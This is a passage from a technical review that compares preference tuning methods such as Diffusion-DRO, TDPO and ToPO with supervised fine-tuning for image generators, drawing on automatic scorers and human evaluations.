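Against Diffusion-DRO, the supervised model did slightly better on all four scorers after DPO and about the same after KTO. After SPO, it did about as poorly as the untuned model on three of the four. Wu and colleagues suggest that supervised training had made the model's images more alike, which left SPO with little contrast to learn from. These comparisons are indirect, and two models that do equally well against Diffusion-DRO may not do equally well against each other.

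Diffusion-DRO beats supervised training, but by much less than it beats the base model. Judged by ImageReward, its win rate is 88.6% against the base model and 57.8% against a model that had supervised training on the same pictures. The comparison also favoured the supervised model, because Wu and colleagues chose its checkpoint with the best PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. However, supervised training on only 500 pictures lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts. The drop shrank as Wu and colleagues added training pictures.

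Xian and colleagues found a different trade-off when they ran supervised training on the million captioned pictures until it converged, then continued with DPO. Across four sets of test prompts, the win rate against the base model rose by up to 3 points on PickScore and by 2 to 4 on CLIP, but fell by 10 to 17 points on HPS v2 and by 4 to 9 on ImageReward.

Their preference pairs may explain this. Each winner was a picture from the collection, and the loser was generated by the supervised model from an altered prompt, so the two could differ in content, style and quality at once. Training on such pairs teaches the model to match prompts more directly than it teaches appearance.

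Extra training probably does not explain the changes in Xian and colleagues' second stage, because their supervised run had already converged. This is less certain in the other studies. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO added 500 updates after the supervised training, so the two models did not have equal training budgets. Wu and colleagues varied the number of training pictures, and Diffusion-DRO stayed ahead of supervised training on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For Stable Diffusion XL, the ToPO comparison uses only one released supervised checkpoint, so a shorter supervised run or better training pictures might have done less harm.

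### Gains that need no human preferences

Diffusion-DRO shows how much of a preference method can consist of supervised training. Before the final adjustments, its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t,t,c)\|^2 \;-\; \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{old}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is a selected picture with noise $\bar\epsilon$ added, $x_t$ is a noisy image that a recent copy of the model produced while sampling, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{old}}$ is that copy's noise estimate. The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss on the selected pictures, the only loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. The second term pushes the model away from images it recently generated. A threshold stops training on examples where the model already favours the selected picture by a wide enough margin.

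For example, if the error on the selected picture is 0.10 and the distance from the old estimate is 0.02, the loss is 0.08. Training lowers the loss by reducing the error or increasing the distance.

The rejected images are the model's own outputs, and no person rejected them. Human preferences enter only through HPS v2, a model trained on human choices, which was used to pick the 500 selected images. The lead over supervised fine-tuning, between 58% and 71% on the four scorers, therefore comes from having rejected images to move away from.

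TDPO goes further and uses no human choices at all. A language model rewrites the caption of a picture so that it no longer fits, for instance by changing "inside" to "outside". The edits cover objects, attributes, spatial arrangement and setting. The loss is then the DPO loss with one picture and two prompts, instead of one prompt and two pictures:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^{w}_\theta-e^{w}_{\mathrm{ref}})-(e^{l}_\theta-e^{l}_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

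where $e^w$ is the squared error in predicting the noise given the correct caption and $e^l$ the error given the altered one. If the model predicts the noise equally well with either caption, it is ignoring the difference between them, and training widens the gap. Left unchecked, this damaged the pictures after a few steps, so Xian and colleagues cap the error on the altered caption. The problem resembles the one Fu and colleagues found in Diffusion-DPO, where pushing away from the loser also worsened the model's predictions for the winner.

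Starting from the supervised model, TDPO raised the win rate against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 71.2% to 75.2% on PickScore, from 62.0% to 69.2% on HPS v2, from 72.8% to 82.6% on ImageReward and from 50.8% to 56.0% on CLIP. DPO, which trained on pairs built from the same altered captions, did worse than TDPO on all four metrics. TDPO's lead over DPO is less certain if only TDPO had the cap on the error.

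TDPO's advantage over supervised training mostly disappeared when both used Pick-a-Pic's winning images. The two methods were within 1.5 points on PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, and TDPO was 8.4 points behind on HPS v2. The supervised figures came from the DSPO paper, so differences in test settings could account for part of this result.

A gain over supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that human preferences supplied useful information. Some of the gain may come from training against any plausible negative example. A developer can check this by replacing the rejected pictures with the model's own output or by altering captions. If the result is just as good, the human comparisons were unnecessary.

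### What people preferred

The recent studies rely on automatic scorers for nearly all of these comparisons, and their human evaluations omit the most important baseline, a model with supervised fine-tuning alone. The human comparisons in the ToPO study did not include any supervised model. Wu and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare Diffusion-DRO with the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and with two models that had supervised training followed by a preference method.

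| People compared Diffusion-DRO with | Share preferring Diffusion-DRO |
|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 75% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 56.67% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 66.67% |

These rates give Diffusion-DRO odds of 3 to 1 against the untuned model and 1.31 to 1 against the model with supervised training and DPO. If odds multiply, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the model with supervised training and DPO should have odds of about 2.3 to 1 against the untuned model, a win rate of 70%. Most of the gain that people noticed would then already be present after supervised training and DPO, though we cannot tell from the study how much each stage contributed.

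The sample may also be small. All three rates match whole numbers of wins out of 60 (45, 34 and 40), though a larger multiple of 60 would fit too. If each comparison had only 60 independent answers, the 56.67% would have a margin of error of about 12.5 points, and the lead over supervised training with DPO could be due to chance.

The ToPO results suggest that reward models can exaggerate differences that people hardly notice. People preferred ToPO to the untuned Stable Diffusion XL in 66.0% of comparisons and to Diffusion-DPO in 63.3%. If ties were equally common in both comparisons, the same calculation gives Diffusion-DPO only about a 53% win rate against the untuned model. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, PickScore and HPS v2 scored Diffusion-DPO's images higher 72% and 78% of the time. The human estimate has a margin of error of at least ten points, so a modest preference for Diffusion-DPO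 is possible, but a win rate as high as the scorers' is unlikely.

### Published pipelines and the gap for masked-token generators

Reports on complete tuning pipelines often lack comparisons that separate the effects of each stage. Stable Diffusion 3's developers had people compare DPO-tuned models with the base models. Emu's developers stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so their large win rates show the effect of fine-tuning on good pictures, but not whether preference tuning would have raised those rates further.

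For masked-token generators, a direct comparison between preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning is missing. The main results for Mask-GRPO and MaskSense include untuned models and other reinforcement-learning methods, but no supervised model. The Muse study included a supervised model but no preference-tuned one.

Ma and colleagues come closest to this comparison with MaskGRPO on MMaDA. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 0.04, and adding a supervised stage before it raised the score by another 0.07. They did not report results for supervised training alone. The supervised stage used pictures from GPT-4o, which fits the pattern that supervised training works well when the training pictures are better than the model's own.

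Anyone running GRPO on a masked-token generator can build the missing supervised baseline with little extra work, because the run already generates and scores the pictures. The developer keeps the highest-scoring picture in each group, hides a random share of its tokens and trains the model with the ordinary masked-token loss. This baseline uses the same reward and prompts as the GRPO run but does not train on the lower-scoring pictures. For a fair comparison, the supervised model should generate its own new pictures as it improves, with the same number of rounds and the same guidance scale as the GRPO run.

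The result could differ from Hu and colleagues' result for diffusion models, where training on the best newly generated pictures barely improved Stable Diffusion 1.5. With MaskSense's full 64 rounds, the supervised model would learn from pictures of normal quality instead of ones generated in fewer rounds.
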